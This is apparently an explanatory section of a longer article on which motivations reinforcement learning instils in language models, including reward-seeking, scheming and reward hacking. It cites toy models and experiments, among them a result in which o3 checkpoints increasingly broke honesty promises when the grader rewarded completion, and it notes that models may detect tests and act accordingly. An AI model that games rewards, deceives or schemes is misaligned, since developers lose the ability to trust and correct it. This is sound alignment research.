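Redwood Research suggests "honest tests" to distinguish some of these motivations. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A pure reward-seeker should set the reward to its maximum, even though this reveals its motive and could lead developers to remove it. An influence-seeker should decline, as should a schemer that expects to lose its chance of deployment if it accepts. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that developers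 had trained against such tests might learn not to believe it.

### What breaks the tie

If several motives earn the same reward, some other property must decide between them. Redwood Research calls these properties implicit priors and discusses two.

One factor is how broadly a motivation applies. Every task can strengthen a single goal that applies in all situations, while only coding tasks strengthen a drive that applies only to coding. Regularisation, which penalises complexity in a network, may also favour a single goal. Both factors count in favour of fitness-seekers and schemers, and against kludges.

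A schemer also does unnecessary reasoning, because it has to check whether good behaviour still serves its long-term goal. In training the answer is always yes, so the check never changes what the model does. Redwood Research suggests that the check might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

There is no reason to expect the policy gradient alone to remove the check, because a step that never affects the reward gets an average push of zero, like the coding model's pointless comments. Removing it would take some other pressure, such as a penalty on long reasoning or interference from updates for other tasks.

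Another way to predict which motivation training will produce is to count the goals that would earn the same reward. Joe Carlsmith discusses this counting argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to perform well in training, while few goals match what the developers intended. If training favours none of the goals that perform equally well, it will therefore probably produce a schemer.

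Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. A task with ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has 1,024 possible cases. If training covers half of them, 2⁵¹² rules fit the training data perfectly. Only one of these rules gets all the remaining cases right, and almost all of them do about as well as chance on those cases. Networks nevertheless often generalise well, because training reaches some rules far more easily than others.

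The chance that training produces some motive from a family is therefore the number of motives in that family multiplied by the average chance of reaching each one. If there are 1,000 scheming goals and training reaches each with a probability of one in a million, their combined probability is 0.1%. A single habit with a probability of 1% would be ten times as likely as all of them together.

This reply refutes the argument from counting alone, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely, since nobody has measured these probabilities. The reply also applies to Turner's remark that training selects equally for reward and many other goals. The number of alternatives doesn't make reward-seeking improbable if language models learn to think about graders particularly easily.

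### The motive that is already common

One of these probabilities depends on how common a motive is when reinforcement learning begins. The research group Geodesic studied this in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. In one model, an aligned motive and a misaligned one succeed equally often in training, while an ineffective one usually fails. Outside training, the aligned motive still succeeds and the misaligned one fails.

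*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the rule for equally rewarded outcomes also holds for policies in a mixture if they earn the maximum reward. Whichever of the two successful motives is more common at first therefore extends its lead, and a developer would see the same rise in reward either way. The runs in Geodesic's simulation looked identical during training and differed only outside it.

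Geodesic also examined a case with unequal rewards, in which honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because some tasks are too hard, while hacks always earn 1. If hacks are rare at first, the policy learns to solve the tasks honestly, but with enough further training it learns to hack. In this idealised model, once failures have disappeared, a hack that accounts for 1% of attempts takes about 270 units of training time to reach 50%, and one that accounts for 0.1% takes about 2,500. A low initial rate of hacking can therefore delay the higher-reward motivation for a long time but can't stop it from taking over.

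Barzdukas and colleagues tested which policies training selects in small language models. They trained Gemma 3 1B on a mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. But Alice earned more reward than Bob in training, so the experiment does not test what happens when two policies earn the same reward.

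In another experiment, a model learned three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused questions from later years. The examples it learned from contained these policies in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies answer equally well. The 2025 policy ended with 81% of the probability, making it at least 4.3 times as common as the 2026 policy, compared with 3 times in the examples. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers built the policies into the model deliberately, and motives in an ordinary language model may not be so separate.

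### When a broad motive overtakes a common one

Reward-seeking may be rare at first and still win. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay with a mathematical toy model, proposes conditions under which this happens. The model sorts attempts in each environment, or type of task, into those that reason about getting reward and those that don't. The expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of such attempts (the reward-seeking skill), and l is the average reward of the others (the local skill). If each of the three quantities has its own logit, gradient ascent on R changes the logits at these rates:

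- logit of p: α_p × p(1 − p) × (s − l)
- logit of s: α_s × p × s(1 − s)
- logit of l: α_l × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

The α terms are learnabilities, which set how fast each quantity can change. Reward-seeking becomes more common while s is greater than l. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. The final reward can therefore be the same with or without reward-seeking, and which of the two results depends on what happens during training.

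In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a higher skill and spreading before the local skill catches up, or by starting without this advantage but improving fast enough to overtake the local skill. If the two skills are equal and equally easy to learn, the more common kind of attempt wins because it gets more practice.

When training uses several environments, an update in one also has some effect in the others. The essay's main result is that reward-seeking wins with enough environments if it starts with a higher skill and the habit of reasoning about reward transfers well, but local skills hardly transfer. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments are required, and the relation is roughly linear on a log-log plot.

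While the probability p of reward-seeking is small, training lowers 1/p by the number of environments times the gap between the reward-seeking skill and the local skill, summed over training. Suppose the reward-seeking skill starts at 80% and the local skill at 20%, all learnabilities are 1, and the habit of reward-seeking transfers fully between environments while skills don't transfer at all. The summed gap is then about 3.9 by the time the local skill catches up. With one environment and a starting probability of 1%, 1/p falls from 100 to about 96, so the probability rises only to 1.04%. Reward-seeking needs about 26 environments to take over from a start of 1%, about 260 from 0.1% and about 2,600 from 0.01%. If only a tenth of each update to the habit reaches the other environments, it needs about 250 environments from a start of 1%.

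*Physics of RL* also reports simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in similarity, starting skills and learnability. The same pattern appeared when reward-seeking had higher skill on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The simulations were adjusted to make different arrangements of environments comparable, so only the slopes are meaningful, not the absolute numbers.

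These conclusions all depend on assumptions that *Physics of RL* describes as possibly unrealistic. The model treats reward-seeking as all or nothing, adds up transfers linearly, trains on all environments at once, and assumes that practice without reward-seeking doesn't improve attempts with it. Relaxing the last assumption would probably help reward-seeking, since a reward-seeker could use skills developed in other attempts. A penalty for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking involves would hinder it.

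Varied training does not favour reward-seeking alone. An honest attempt to follow the instructions is useful in many environments, just as arithmetic is, and the equations would be the same if p were the probability of such an attempt. They support the idea that varied training favours broad motives, but which one it favours most depends on skills and rates of transfer that researchers have not yet measured.

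### Evidence from trained language models

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's actions depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and act accordingly.

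They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing Python lists and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then measured how often each copy wrote lists in a given way. If R₁ is the rate when the grader prefers it and R₂ the rate when users do, the measure is

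gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The contrast between the parties' preferences is essential because, when an earlier version described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others agreed. The researchers also checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

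They applied the test to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning continued, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

In a further task, the model had to break an explicit promise to be honest in order to complete its work. The documents put OpenAI's leadership on the opposite side from the grader:

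| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty therefore produced nearly all of the difference, by making the model more honest.

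This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than gaming a test or mentioning a grader, because the researchers manipulated the beliefs directly. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, so counting such remarks would barely have told them apart. But the result doesn't meet Turner's standard. The grader in the promise task rewarded completing the work, so the model never had to give up the task for the reward, and it did not tamper with the reward signal.

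The behavioural selection model would predict the increase during training if reward-seeking earned more reward. The increase does not test the claim about varied environments, because the researchers did not compare runs with more and less variety. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their measure can't distinguish fitness-seekers from schemers.

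They then compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to hack rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In this model, training on specification gaming greatly strengthened concern with the grader, though the two may be different things, as Turner argues.
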